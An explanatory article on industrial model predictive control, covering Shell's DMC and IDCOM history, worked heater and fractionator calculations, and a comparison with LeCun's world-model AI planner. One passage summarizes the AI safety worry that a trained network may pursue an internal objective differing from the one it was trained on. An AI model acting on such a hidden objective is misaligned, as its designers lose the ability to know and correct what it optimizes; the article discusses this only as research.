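# Industrial model predictive control as a precedent for AI systems that optimize at run time

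## What model predictive control does, and why AI researchers cite it

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of controlling a physical process by computer. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict where different series of adjustments would lead. It selects the series with the best predicted result, makes only the first adjustment, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Engineers developed the method for power plants and oil refineries, where it has been used since the 1970s, and later applied it to chemicals, food processing, cars and aerospace. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications that vendors had reported by 1999.

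The method now attracts interest outside engineering because some AI researchers propose the same loop as the core of a general AI system. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. His version replaces the engineers' process model with a learned world model, a neural network trained on data to predict the consequences of actions. If the two are the same kind of system, half a century of industrial practice is evidence about how such an AI system would behave and how people could supervise it. How much of that evidence applies depends on what the loop consists of and which parts the AI version replaces.

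### The loop

Control engineers sort the quantities in a plant by what the controller can do with them. A manipulated variable is one the controller may change, such as a fuel flow. A controlled variable is one it must hold at a target or within limits, such as a temperature. A disturbance variable is one that affects the process but that the controller cannot change, such as the temperature of the incoming feed.

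At each control interval, often a minute, the controller reads all of these and compares the newest measurement with the value its model predicted. In most of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, it then adds the difference to every later prediction. For example, if the model predicted 2.0 and the sensor reads 1.7, the controller lowers all later predictions by 0.3. Next it works out where the process should settle, given the current limits. Finally it solves an optimization problem to find a series of adjustments that would take the process there, sends the first to the plant and discards the rest.

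The controller discards most of each plan because the later steps rest on predictions, and new measurements arrive before those steps are due. By the fifth minute, for example, it will have several measurements that it lacked when it planned that minute's adjustment. The method gets its feedback by re-solving the problem with these measurements. The idea is older than its industrial use. Qin and Badgwell trace it to a 1963 paper by Propoi and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, and credit industry with making it work on operating units.

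The optimization problem needs a cost, a single number that is lower for better plans. According to Qin and Badgwell, all the products in their survey minimize, at least approximately, some version of this sum:

J = Σ (j = 1 … P) [ Q·(output error)² + T·(limit violation)² ] + Σ (j = 0 … M−1) [ R·(input deviation)² + S·(input change)² ]

The output error is the distance between a controlled variable and its desired path. The input deviation is the distance between a manipulated variable and its preferred resting value. The weights Q, T, R and S set how much each term counts. The last term, move suppression, penalizes quick changes to the manipulated variables. The controller predicts P steps ahead, the prediction horizon, and plans adjustments for M steps. The window of P steps moves forward with each new calculation, so engineers call it a receding horizon.

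A hard constraint is a limit that no accepted plan may break, and it is not part of the sum. Every product in the survey lets engineers set hard constraints on the manipulated variables. A plan may break a soft constraint, but this adds a penalty to the sum, the T term. Most products treat limits on the controlled variables as soft, since a large disturbance can push a temperature past its limit whatever the controller does.

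### A heater worked by hand

Take a heater whose temperature above the surrounding room is y and whose fuel flow is u. From one step to the next it follows

y(next) = 0.8y + 0.4u

so it keeps four fifths of its warmth and gains 0.4 for each unit of fuel. The target is 10, and u may be at most 8. Suppose the controller predicts a single step and minimizes

(10 − y(next))² + 0.64·(change in u)²

At the start, y and u are both 0. A fuel flow of u would bring the heater to 0.4u, so the cost is (10 − 0.4u)² + 0.64u². Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.6u = 8, so u = 5 and the temperature rises to 2. Without move suppression, the formula would have given u = 25, three times the limit.

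At the second step, leaving the fuel at 5 would give 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.6, an error of 6.4. With these numbers, the optimal change in u is always half the error that would remain if the fuel stayed unchanged, because 0.4 ÷ (0.4² + 0.64) = 0.5. The controller would therefore raise u by 3.2, to 8.2, but the hard constraint limits u to 8, and y becomes 4.8.

The first pair of columns below continues this calculation. The second pair shows the same heater with a longer horizon: the cost now adds up the errors at the next five steps, and each plan consists of one change in fuel which it then holds. (Two of the surveyed products also plan a single move.)

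| Step | u, one-step horizon | y | u, five-step horizon | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 4.80 | 8.00 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 7.04 | 7.06 | 7.43 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 8.83 | 6.28 | 8.46 |
| 5 | 7.87 | 10.21 | 5.77 | 9.07 |
| 6 | 7.21 | 11.05 | 5.46 | 9.44 |
| 7 | 6.35 | 11.38 | 5.28 | 9.67 |

The one-step controller overshoots the target of 10 and peaks at about 11.4, even though its model is perfect and it chooses the move that minimizes its objective at every step. A fuel flow of 5 holds this heater at 10, while a flow of 8 would eventually bring it to 16. After step 4, the temperature is 8.83 and the fuel flow is still 8. Leaving it there would make the next reading 10.27, an error of only 0.27, so the controller cuts the fuel by just 0.13. The larger errors would come later, and the objective doesn't include them until they are one step away. By then, move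 suppression penalizes the large fuel cut needed to correct them quickly.

The five-step controller starts cutting fuel at step 3, while the temperature is still below 6, and approaches 10 from below. Its advantage remains when the penalty is raised fivefold to keep the five error terms from outweighing it, with y peaking at about 10.01. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers generally make the horizon long enough to include the full settled effect of every planned move. By that rule, even a five-step horizon is short for this heater, which takes about fourteen steps to get 95% of the way to a new resting temperature.

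### Where the controller sits in a plant

In a refinery, u would usually be a target for a base-layer controller rather than a valve position. A base-layer controller is a simple feedback loop that holds one flow, pressure or temperature at its target. Most of these loops use PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, without prediction or search.

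Qin and Badgwell describe four layers of control in a typical plant. A plant-wide optimizer runs about once a day and computes the most profitable steady settings for each unit. An optimizer for each unit runs about every hour, often with a more detailed model. The MPC runs every minute and moves the unit from one steady state to the next while keeping it within its limits. The PID loops run every second.

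Richalet and colleagues, who published the first account of industrial MPC in 1976, already argued that the money comes from the layer above the MPC, which sets its targets. A steadier process is more profitable only because it lets the plant move its target closer to a limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 5% of some impurity. If the impurity swings by 2 points either way, the plant has to aim at 3%. If better control narrows the swing to half a point, the plant can aim at 4.5%, and the product costs less to make.

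This arrangement also keeps the MPC's task narrow. In its usual industrial form, the controller receives targets from the layer above, sends targets to the layer below, and plans over the time its unit needs to settle. It does not set the plant's purpose, or even define what counts as profit over the coming month.

### Systems that someone optimized, and systems that optimize

Both a PID loop and an MPC pull a temperature back to its target, but only the MPC searches through possible plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an AI safety paper, gives a precise version of this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches over possibilities and selects those that do well by some objective, which includes planning algorithms. On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. Filan's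 *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* gives the standard illustration. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because someone optimized its shape, but it optimizes nothing itself.

The heater example shows that a controller's behaviour may not reveal whether it is optimizing. The one-step controller always changes u by half the predicted error and stops at 8. An engineer could work out that rule in advance, store it on a chip and remove the optimizer, and the fuel flow would be identical at every step. But suppose the burner ages until each unit of fuel adds only 0.2 to the temperature, and someone corrects that number in the model. The optimizer will then change u by 0.29 of the predicted error without anyone deriving the new figure, while the chip will still use one half.

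Early industrial MPC did less calculation at run time than its name suggests. Shell's first published algorithm ignored limits, so engineers could do the heavy part of the calculation in advance and store only the few numbers that determined the first move. Once they added hard limits, the controller had to do much more of the calculation at run time.

A trained policy is similar to the stored rule but much larger. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network by trial and reward until its actions score well, and the finished network then maps each situation directly to an action. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum post that summarizes another writer's taxonomy, uses "direct optimization" for computing the best answer when it is needed and "amortised optimization" for doing the computation beforehand. The post treats these as the ends of a spectrum,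 with hybrids in between.

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its tendency to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. By that definition, a heater with an ordinary PID loop is also an optimizing system. That is reasonable, but the structural definition, which depends on what is inside the system, is more useful for comparing industrial controllers with AI designs because it identifies where the objective is. In an MPC the objective is a line in a configuration file, and an engineer who finds the heater sluggish can lower 0.64 to 0.3. A trained policy has no such line. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, explained the worry that a trained network may itself carry out optimization, and that its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.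 This worry does not apply to the search inside an MPC, because people wrote its objective, but it can apply to any part of the system that is trained.

### LeCun's claim

LeCun has linked his design to MPC for several years. In the position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, LeCun (2022) wrote that models predicting the next state from the current state and a candidate action had been standard in optimal control since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. This dating is loose because the moving-horizon loop came later than the predictive models. In slides from April 2022, LeCun distinguished two modes of acting. In Mode 1, a policy computes an action reactively. In Mode 2, which he described as "akin to" MPC, the system optimizes a sequence of actions against a world model.

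LeCun (2023) later used stronger wording in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT. He showed a planner that applies one world model over several time steps, adds up costs along the predicted path and searches for the actions with the lowest total. On the slide he wrote, "This is identical to Model Predictive Control (MPC)". The same line appears in the slides for his Harvard lecture the following March, also titled *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024).

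Most of the parts correspond. Perception matches state estimation, the world model matches the process model, and the task cost matches the output-error term. LeCun also includes guardrail objectives, cost terms meant to keep the actions safe. Another slide in the MIT set, however, calls the planning cycle only "akin to classical" MPC, which is more accurate. LeCun's list of search methods includes the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs, but no product in Qin and Badgwell's survey uses tree search. His cost also has a trainable part, a critic that learns to predict future costs, whereas engineers write a refinery controller's cost by hand. The MIT slides also describe a hybrid of the stored rule and the optimizer, in which a policy is trained on the planner's solutions so that the system can later act without planning or give the planner a good first guess.

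LeCun bases advice to his field on this supposed identity. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), presented at Brown University on 1 April 2026, he told fellow scientists to "abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) also reported a slide urging researchers to "abandon" well-established methods. The earlier MIT and Harvard slides give the same advice in the same terms.

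LeCun's reason is that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called a bad and possibly dangerous way to act, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His slides divide agents into those that map a state directly to an action and those that use a world model to search for actions. He places agents built on large language models in the first group. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he grants, however, that some systems built on language models do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best. In his view, a pure language model lacks both this search and a model of how actions change the world.

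He also proposes using world models for industrial control. AMI Labs, the company he chairs, which has raised over $1 billion, lists industrial process control first among its intended applications. In the conversation with Manyika, he names controlling industrial processes and robots as uses for a world model. The Brown slides give an Airbus A380, with 25,000 sensors, as an example of a system whose behaviour such a model could learn from data.

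LeCun also proposes a hierarchy like the one in a refinery, in which each level sets subgoals for the level below. For a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level plans to reach the airport, and a lower level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. In a refinery, engineers decide by hand which layer handles which variables and how often it runs. LeCun wants a machine to learn the levels, but he told the Brown audience that nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning.

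### What a precedent would have to show

The refinery record supports LeCun's design only if run-time optimization deserves the credit for it. In a plant, the MPC controller works above PID loops that respond every second and below optimizers that choose its targets. It stays within limits that engineers wrote for that unit, and operators can intervene. A good safety record for this whole system is little evidence that a planner would be safe without the other parts. A useful case therefore has to show both what the optimizer contributed and what the equipment and people around it prevented.

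The model is a harder obstacle. Of the applications in Qin and Badgwell's survey, 4,542 used linear MPC and 93, about 2%, used nonlinear MPC. Linearity affects the search as well as the prediction. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software reliably finds it. This is generally not guaranteed with a neural network, so the search may settle on a poor plan.

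Engineers also fit linear models through careful tests, typically running the unit around the clock for 5 to 15 days and stepping each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times. They then use the fitted model within the range of conditions they tested. Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted purely to data, including neural networks, generally cannot predict reliably beyond that range. One commercial product of the 1990s already contained a neural network, but its makers had little faith in the network outside its training data. The controller therefore computed a confidence index and, when the index fell, gradually switched from the network to a linear model. The problems still to solve in LeCun's 2023 slides include planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in parts of the world where the model is uncertain. The industrial cases are relevant to his proposal to the extent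 that they show how an optimizer behaves when its model is wrong, and whether the remedies depend on the model being simple.

Qin and Badgwell invited only companies with documented successes to take part in their survey. These vendors supplied the figures and decided for themselves what counted as one application. The count shows that model predictive control can run in thousands of places, but it does not include a failure rate or the number of controllers that operators later switched off. Evidence on those points has to come from individual plants and machines for which someone published the objective, the limits and what happened.

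## How Shell built the first refinery controllers

In 1963 Shell moved Charles Cutler, a chemical engineer at its Houston refinery, to a research group working on the catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. The group computed the most profitable settings for the unit but could not keep it at those settings. They lay where several limits met, and the PID loops kept cycling around their targets. Cutler told the trade magazine Control Global four decades later that this problem was one of his reasons for going to graduate school.

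Control theorists had already developed an optimal controller, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) method, in the early 1960s. It had an early impact in aerospace, but it generally didn't account for operating limits, which hindered its use in process plants. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture was an even bigger obstacle, because plant engineers either had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

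### Cutler's proposal and the 1973 strike

In August 1969 Cutler sent a thesis proposal to his supervisor at the University of Houston. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) includes the proposal and some of his later correspondence. Cutler listed six requirements for the controller, including that it choose its moves by profit, plan future moves, correct its own prediction errors, approach a target that sits on a limit without crossing it, and allow for the limited range of valves and compressors. He sketched two versions. One found the moves by least squares and, by his count, met four of the requirements, but it left out profit and the limits on valves. To include those, the other used linear programming, a standard way of finding the most profitable point within a set of linear limits.

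Cutler was able to test the idea in 1973, when workers at Shell's New Orleans refinery went on strike and office staff took over the plant. He was process manager of the cracking department, so he needed nobody's permission. He had to stay inside the refinery for three or four months, and he programmed the simpler, least-squares version there. It adjusted the fuel to the furnace that preheats the cracker's feed, to hold the outlet temperature steady while the feed rate, inlet temperature and fuel gas quality varied.

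Then a feed pump failed, and the inlet temperature fell 75 degrees in ten minutes. Cutler recalled that the outlet temperature dropped only 2 to 3 degrees, where a PID controller would normally have let it drop 25 to 30. A plain PID loop is a weak comparison because it responds only after the outlet temperature has changed. Cutler's program modeled how cold feed would affect the outlet, so it could add fuel before the outlet cooled. Engineers call this feedforward, and it does not require an optimizer. Cutler and his colleague Brian Ramaker later made a fairer comparison, using a PID controller with its own feedforward compensator. According to Qin and Badgwell, the new controller still handled changes in inlet temperature better.

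Skogestad and Adams argue that Cutler alone deserves credit for the method, which engineers often attribute to Shell. In correspondence from January 1976, a Shell manager wrote that the company could not patent the technique because it had been in commercial use for more than a year. Shell applied for a patent anyway in October 1979, naming Prett, Ramaker and Cutler as the inventors. It received the patent, *Dynamic matrix control method*, in 1982.

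### From step tests to a dynamic matrix

Dynamic matrix control (DMC) starts with a step test. Engineers let the plant settle, change one manipulated variable by a fixed amount, and record every controlled variable until the plant settles again. In the patent's example, they take a reading every two minutes for 70 minutes, which gives 35 values for each controlled variable. They divide these values by the size of the change to get the step-response coefficients, which are the effects of a one-unit change after one interval, two intervals and so on.

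The method assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect, and that the effects of separate changes add up. Cutler acknowledged in 1969 that real processes are nonlinear, but argued that engineers could treat them as linear within the region of interest. If so, one test for each manipulated variable is enough to predict the result of any series of moves.

According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers make the test steps large enough for the response to be at least six times as large as the noise. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but nobody may retune the PID loops during the test, because the controller will act through those loops and the measured response includes their behaviour. If someone substantially retunes them later, the engineers may need a new model. Qin and Badgwell found no tool for deciding when the data were adequate, so engineers generally tested longer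 than necessary. They also found no good way to check whether a model had deteriorated since installation.

The heater from the previous section can show what happens to the coefficients. An engineer who does not know its equation raises the fuel flow by one unit and records temperature rises of 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18 over the next four steps, on the way to a final rise of 2. Suppose the controller predicts four steps ahead and plans two moves, one now and one at the next step. The dynamic matrix A then has four rows and two columns:

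| Predicted temperature | Effect of a unit move now | Effect of a unit move one step later |
|---|---|---|
| after 1 step | 0.40 | 0 |
| after 2 steps | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| after 3 steps | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| after 4 steps | 1.18 | 0.98 |

The second column is the first column shifted down by one row, since a later move has the same effects later. Let e be the list of errors that the controller predicts if it leaves the fuel alone, and Δu the list of planned moves. The moves will change the errors to e − AΔu, so the controller minimizes

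|e − AΔu|² + λ|Δu|²

where λ is the weight on move suppression. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Δu = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀe

The heater starts at 0 with a target of 10, so all four predicted errors are 10. With λ = 0, the formula gives a fuel increase of 25 followed by a cut of 20. All four predicted temperatures then equal the target, but the plan requires three times the maximum fuel flow. With λ = 0.64, the formula gives two increases, of 7.91 and 1.77.

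The stored rule for the first move is the first row of this solution. For the heater, it is

first move = 0.2435e₁ + 0.2085e₂ + 0.1805e₃ + 0.1581e₄

The cracker in the patent has four manipulated variables with 15 planned moves each and two controlled variables with 35 predictions each, so its matrix has 70 rows and 60 columns. As long as no limit interferes, however, the stored rule has only four rows of 70 numbers, which suited the small refinery computers of the 1970s.

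In the last part of the method, the controller uses its latest prediction error to correct later predictions. After the first move, the model predicts a temperature of 3.16. If the sensor reads 2.80, the controller lowers all its later predictions by 0.36. It now expects errors of 4.67, 2.65, 1.03 and −0.27 over the next four steps, and the rule above gives a further increase of 1.83. If the reading had matched the prediction, the increase would have been 1.55. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, point out that this correction is optimal only for a disturbance that stays constant indefinitely. It still removes any lasting gap between the output and its target.

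Either increase would take the fuel flow above its limit of 8, which does not appear anywhere in the formula.

### The cracker and the quadratic program

Limits mattered more on the cracker itself than on its preheat furnace. In a catalytic cracker, hot catalyst breaks up the oil in a reactor and collects carbon. The catalyst then flows to a regenerator, where air burns the carbon off, before returning to the reactor. Too little air leaves carbon on the catalyst and makes the reactor less efficient. After-burning, in which combustion continues beyond the catalyst bed, is also a risk, and one of the patent's two controlled variables is the distance from that condition. The manipulated variables are the feed temperature, the feed rate, the air flow and the temperature that determines how fast the catalyst circulates. Because the catalyst moves between the two vessels, a change in one soon affects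 the other.

David Prett and R. D. Gillette, who described Shell's cracker application in 1980, modified DMC to respect absolute limits on the manipulated variables. When a planned value came close to a limit, the program added an equation to the model that would drive the value back. Because the program added these equations while running, Prett and Gillette split the calculation so that the computer had to solve only a small extra problem for the active limits. Shell had completed four such applications by 1980 and was working on two more.

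In another remedy described in the patent, the program removes a manipulated variable that cannot make its planned move and recalculates the moves of the others to compensate. The inventors handled equipment failures similarly, setting the permitted move of a failed input to zero so that control could continue with the remaining inputs.

Qin and Badgwell call the early handling of limits somewhat ad hoc. In 1983 Cutler and two Shell colleagues presented a more systematic version, QDMC, which uses a quadratic program to minimize a quadratic cost subject to linear inequalities. For the heater, neither the first move nor the sum of both moves may exceed 8. The earlier plan of 7.91 and 1.77 breaks the second limit. Cutting off the excess would leave 7.91 and 0.09, whereas the quadratic program gives 7.78 and 0.22, changing the current move because of a limit that the fuel would reach only at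 the next step.

The difference is trivial for a single heater but matters more when several inputs interact, because one burner reaching its limit changes the best settings for the others. The dynamic matrix also lets engineers write limits on the controlled variables as inequalities on the moves. The follow-up patent *Dynamic process control* describes moves that bring a controlled variable towards its target without exceeding a set limit.

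In 1986, Carlos García and A. M. Morshedi of Shell published test results from a pyrolysis furnace, which heats hydrocarbons until they break apart. QDMC adjusted the fuel gas pressure at three burners to control the temperature at three places. It kept the burners within their limits and reduced the interference between the three temperatures. García and Morshedi also reported good results elsewhere at Shell, on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. Hard limits on outputs could leave the quadratic program with no solution, so later products used soft constraints and priorities.

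The older shortcut remained in use after the quadratic program was introduced. DMC-plus, the commercial successor on sale in 1999, fixes an input at its limit and recalculates without that input. Qin and Badgwell find such shortcuts hard to justify in refineries, where a controller has about a minute for each calculation.

### IDCOM, the French counterpart

In France, Jacques Richalet developed the IDCOM package ("identification and command") in 1973. In *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, Skogestad (2025) says Richalet and Cutler probably did not know of each other's work before 1979. Richalet published first, at a conference in 1976 and in a journal in 1978, under the name "model predictive heuristic control". He told Skogestad that the journal paper spent three years under review and that the word "heuristic" was there to satisfy the reviewers.

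IDCOM's model holds the same information as Shell's, but as the differences between successive step-response coefficients, which for the heater are 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 and so on. The two controllers differ more in how they avoid violent moves such as the jump to 25. Shell's engineers penalized the moves, while Richalet's group gave the controller a gradual path to the target, called a reference trajectory. If the heater's path closes 30% of the remaining gap at each step, the first temperature on it is 3, which takes a fuel flow of 7.5. A slower path makes the controller less aggressive and more tolerant of errors in the model. IDCOM also checked limits during its search from the start, while Shell added them later.

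The two groups apparently arrived independently at the same combination of a simple model fitted to plant tests, a finite horizon and a repeated calculation. This suggests that the needs of the plants shaped the design more than one inventor's preferences did. Cutler left Shell in 1984 to found his own firm, by which time Shell had more than 200 DMC installations. His firm competed with Setpoint, which sold IDCOM, until Aspen Technology bought both companies in 1996.

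### What the controllers earned

Richalet's argument about moving the target closer to a limit depends on where the most profitable operating point lies. If profit keeps rising up to the limit, any safety margin costs money, and halving the margin halves the loss. But if profit peaks in the middle of the permitted range, it changes little near the peak, so small swings cost little and a better controller adds little profit. Prett and Gillette observed that the most profitable point for a typical process unit often lies where several limits meet, as Shell's group had found on the cracker.

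Richalet and his colleagues reported a gain of $150,000 a year from the distillation column that separates a cracker's products. The controller steadied the temperatures inside the column, which let the plant draw off more of the light product. At a plant making PVC, energy savings on two columns came to $220,000 a year. Part of these gains came from moving the controllers' targets, whether a person or a program did it. García and Morshedi likewise found QDMC particularly profitable where an on-line optimizer chose the operating point.

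Later claims were larger. Cutler recalled that a controller installed on a Sunoco hydrocracker in 1986 cut energy use by 15% when it was first switched on. He founded the company that sold it, so he had an interest in the figure. Control Global also mentions a presentation in which Texaco engineers estimated that DMC saved their Port Arthur refinery $15,000 to $25,000 a day, or roughly $5 million to $9 million a year. The magazine does not explain how they estimated what the refinery would have earned without DMC. In 2003, Qin and Badgwell still listed how to estimate a control system's benefits among the questions practitioners wanted answered.

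### The spread of MPC, and learned models in plants

The number of applications that vendors reported roughly doubled in four years, from 2,200 in late 1995 to more than 4,600 in 1999. Refining made up 67% of the linear applications that Qin and Badgwell could classify by industry. They could not classify 1,601 of the 4,542, however, so refining's confirmed share of the whole is only 44%. (Their 2002 slides apply the 67% to refining and petrochemicals together, but by the survey's own numbers the two make up 86% of the classified applications.)

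The largest controller in the survey was on an olefins plant and had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Aspen Technology, which reported it, preferred to control a large process with a single application, while other vendors divided the process into parts. A controller for an entire chemical plant might therefore count as one application, and so might an engine controller copied into thousands of cars. The survey's total number of applications also leaves out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil, DuPont and Eastman Chemical installed for themselves. For these reasons, the total is a poor measure of market share.

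Recent descriptions of MPC's standing are less precise. Skogestad and Adams call it the most widely used method for controlling several variables together and write, without giving a count, that most of the world's larger refineries still use the original DMC formulation extensively. Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* (2026) calls MPC foundational in process automation. The controllers have become faster. In a 2010 email, Cutler described one at a Saudi ammonia plant that handled 41 manipulated and 160 controlled variables, ran every ten seconds and finished each calculation in under half a second.

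Qin and Badgwell's survey covers two products that use neural networks. One is the product that fell back on a linear model when its confidence index dropped, and the other is from Pavilion Technologies. Together they accounted for 49 applications, about 1% of the total, and Pavilion reported 43 of these. Pavilion trained its network on historical plant data to predict where the process would settle, and used a simple dynamic model from plant tests to describe how it would get there. The software put bounds on how strongly the network could make an output respond to an input.

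Researchers still mostly propose learned models as components of the same loop. In *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, Lee, Stone and colleagues (2025) review ways to use machine learning to predict nonlinear behaviour, estimate the state of a process from many sensors and assist the optimizer. In such designs the network is an alternative to the step-response model, and the controller still repeats the optimization. Their examples come mainly from 3D printing, chip making and robotics, where a linear model fits less well than in a steadily running refinery. They say generative models inside MPC in manufacturing are "at a very early stage", and they consider PID generally the right choice for simple systems.

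## How engineers write weights, limits and priorities

At a Shell workshop in 1987, David Prett and Manfred Morari set control engineers a test problem, the Shell heavy-oil fractionator. A fractionator is a column that separates hot oil vapour into products with different boiling ranges. Prett and Morari designed their model to include the main difficulties of controlling such a column. It does not represent any real column, as Purba, Triwiyatno and Setiyono (2013) explain in *Desain Model Predictive Control (MPC) pada Shell Heavy Oil Fractionator (SHOF)*.

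Vapour enters at the bottom, three products leave, and three circulating streams of liquid carry heat out of the column. The controller has three manipulated variables: the flow of the top product (u₁), the flow of the side product (u₂) and the heat duty of the bottom circulating stream (u₃), which makes steam. The heat duties of the other two circulating streams are disturbances. The controlled variables are the temperature of the bottom stream and the end points of the top and side products. An end point is the temperature at which the last of a product boils off, a measure of its quality. All numbers are scaled deviations from normal operation, so zero means normal.

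The problem sets these requirements:

- Once the column has settled, both end points must be within 0.005 of zero. During a disturbance they must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
- The bottom temperature must not fall below −0.5.
- All three manipulated variables must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the two product flows may change by at most 0.25 per control interval.
- Within these limits the column should make as much steam as possible, which means keeping u₃ as low as possible.

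The list doesn't include any weights. An engineer has to find numbers that make an optimization problem produce this behaviour.

### The full objective

The products in Qin and Badgwell's survey approximately minimize the cost given in the first section, which adds up four terms over the steps of a plan:

Q·(output error)² + T·s² + R·(input deviation)² + S·(input change)²

The full problem also includes the limits at each step:

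yₘᵢₙ − sⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ yₘₐₓ + sⱼ, with sⱼ ≥ 0

uₘᵢₙ ≤ uⱼ ≤ uₘₐₓ

Δuₘᵢₙ ≤ Δuⱼ ≤ Δuₘₐₓ

The predictions yⱼ must also satisfy the process model. The slack s is how far a plan goes past a limit on a controlled variable. Each variable has its own weight in each term.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Example on the fractionator | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | output error | an end point's distance from zero | the end point returns sooner, with larger moves |
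| T | limit violation | bottom temperature below −0.5 | plans cross the limit by less |
| R | input deviation | u₃'s distance from its most profitable value | inputs settle closer to their targets, possibly at the expense of the outputs |
| S | input change | a step in the top product's flow | moves become smaller, and model mismatch does less harm |

A weight also sets how much an error in one quantity counts relative to an error in a different kind of quantity. In *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the controller of a simulated distillation column minimizes the squared error in the liquid's composition on one tray plus 0.1 times the squared deviation of the reflux ratio, which measures how much condensed liquid returns to the column. An error of 0.01 in the composition therefore adds as much to this sum as a deviation of about 0.03 in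 the reflux ratio.

Two teams working on the Shell column chose very different relative weights. Purba and colleagues gave the two end points a weight of 2.5 each and the bottom temperature 0.1. They multiply each error by its weight before squaring it, so an end-point error counts 625 times as much as an equal temperature error. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2023), a paper about uncertain disturbances, puts weights of 20, 10 and 1 on the squares of the three outputs. Its controller has no steam target and is designed to keep all three outputs near zero.

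Commercial products often leave out some of the terms. Four of the six linear controllers in Qin and Badgwell's survey put no penalty on moves and keep them gentle by other means. DMC-plus penalizes the input deviation only at the end of the plan, and switches itself off if a plan ends far from its steady-state target. Pavilion's controller increases Q along the horizon, so early errors count for less than late ones, which gives smoother control.

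### Limits, zones and paths

The delays in the Shell column show why most products treat limits on the controlled variables as soft. No manipulated variable affects the top end point until 27 minutes after it changes. If an unmeasured disturbance has pushed that end point past 0.5, no plan can bring it back within 27 minutes, and a hard limit would leave the optimization problem without a solution. Qin and Badgwell add that hard limits on controlled variables can make some processes unstable, including ones that first respond in the wrong direction.

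Engineers can combine hard and soft limits. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, studied a refinery column downstream of a catalytic cracker, where a Honeywell controller handles 47 variables. Its engineers placed soft constraints inside the hard ones as a buffer, and set no hard upper limits on the controlled variables, so that the problem would more often have a solution. Even a safety limit can be written as a cost term instead of a constraint, and its weight then determines how firmly the controller holds it. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive fuel blending control for flare gas mitigation* (2026) gives safety-limit violations as an example of a cost term, alongside energy use and tracking error, and safety boundaries as an example of a constraint.

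The output-error term also depends on whether the engineer specifies a fixed target or a zone. Deviations on either side of a fixed target are penalized at every step, which Qin and Badgwell call very aggressive unless something else restrains the controller's moves. A zone adds no penalty while the controlled variable stays between two boundaries, which leaves room for the controller to meet other objectives. Every product in the survey offers both options.

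Six of the products offer the reference trajectory, the gradual path that Richalet's group used in IDCOM, as an option. Its drawback is that it can penalize a fast recovery. For example, a disturbance might push the top end point to 0.4 and then disappear. If the end point then returns to zero faster than the path prescribes, the controller will act to slow it down. Honeywell's product instead uses a funnel whose walls narrow towards the permitted zone, and it penalizes only predictions outside the walls. The engineer sets the slope of the walls with a single ratio, the desired time to return to the zone divided by the time the process takes to respond without control. The funnel also comes close to meeting the first Shell requirement, which was for wide limits during a disturbance and narrow ones afterwards.

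### Steady-state targets and prices

Nearly all the surveyed products use a separate steady-state optimization to calculate where the process should come to rest. They repeat it at every interval because a disturbance, or an operator's new limit, can change the best place to settle. This calculation ignores how the process gets there. For the Shell column without disturbances, it needs only nine of the benchmark's numbers:

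top end point = 4.05u₁ + 1.77u₂ + 5.88u₃

side end point = 5.39u₁ + 5.72u₂ + 6.90u₃

bottom temperature = 4.38u₁ + 4.42u₂ + 7.20u₃

To make more steam, the optimizer lowers u₃. For each unit it lowers u₃, it must raise the top product's flow by 1.57 and cut the side product's flow by 0.28 to keep both end points at zero. Together, these changes lower the bottom temperature by 1.53. The optimizer can lower u₃ to −0.318, where the top product's flow reaches its limit of 0.5 and the temperature is −0.487, just short of its own limit.

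Purba and colleagues expressed the steam requirement indirectly, by giving the bottom temperature a target of −0.5. In their simulation the temperature settled at −0.4867, and they report the 0.0133 difference as a deviation from the target. By the calculation above, no choice of weights could have closed this gap while holding both end points at zero, because the top product's flow was already at its limit.

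This calculation is a linear program, so its solution lies at a corner where limits meet. Small errors in the model can make the solution jump to another corner. Five of the surveyed products instead use a quadratic program, whose solution can lie away from the limits and tends to move less.

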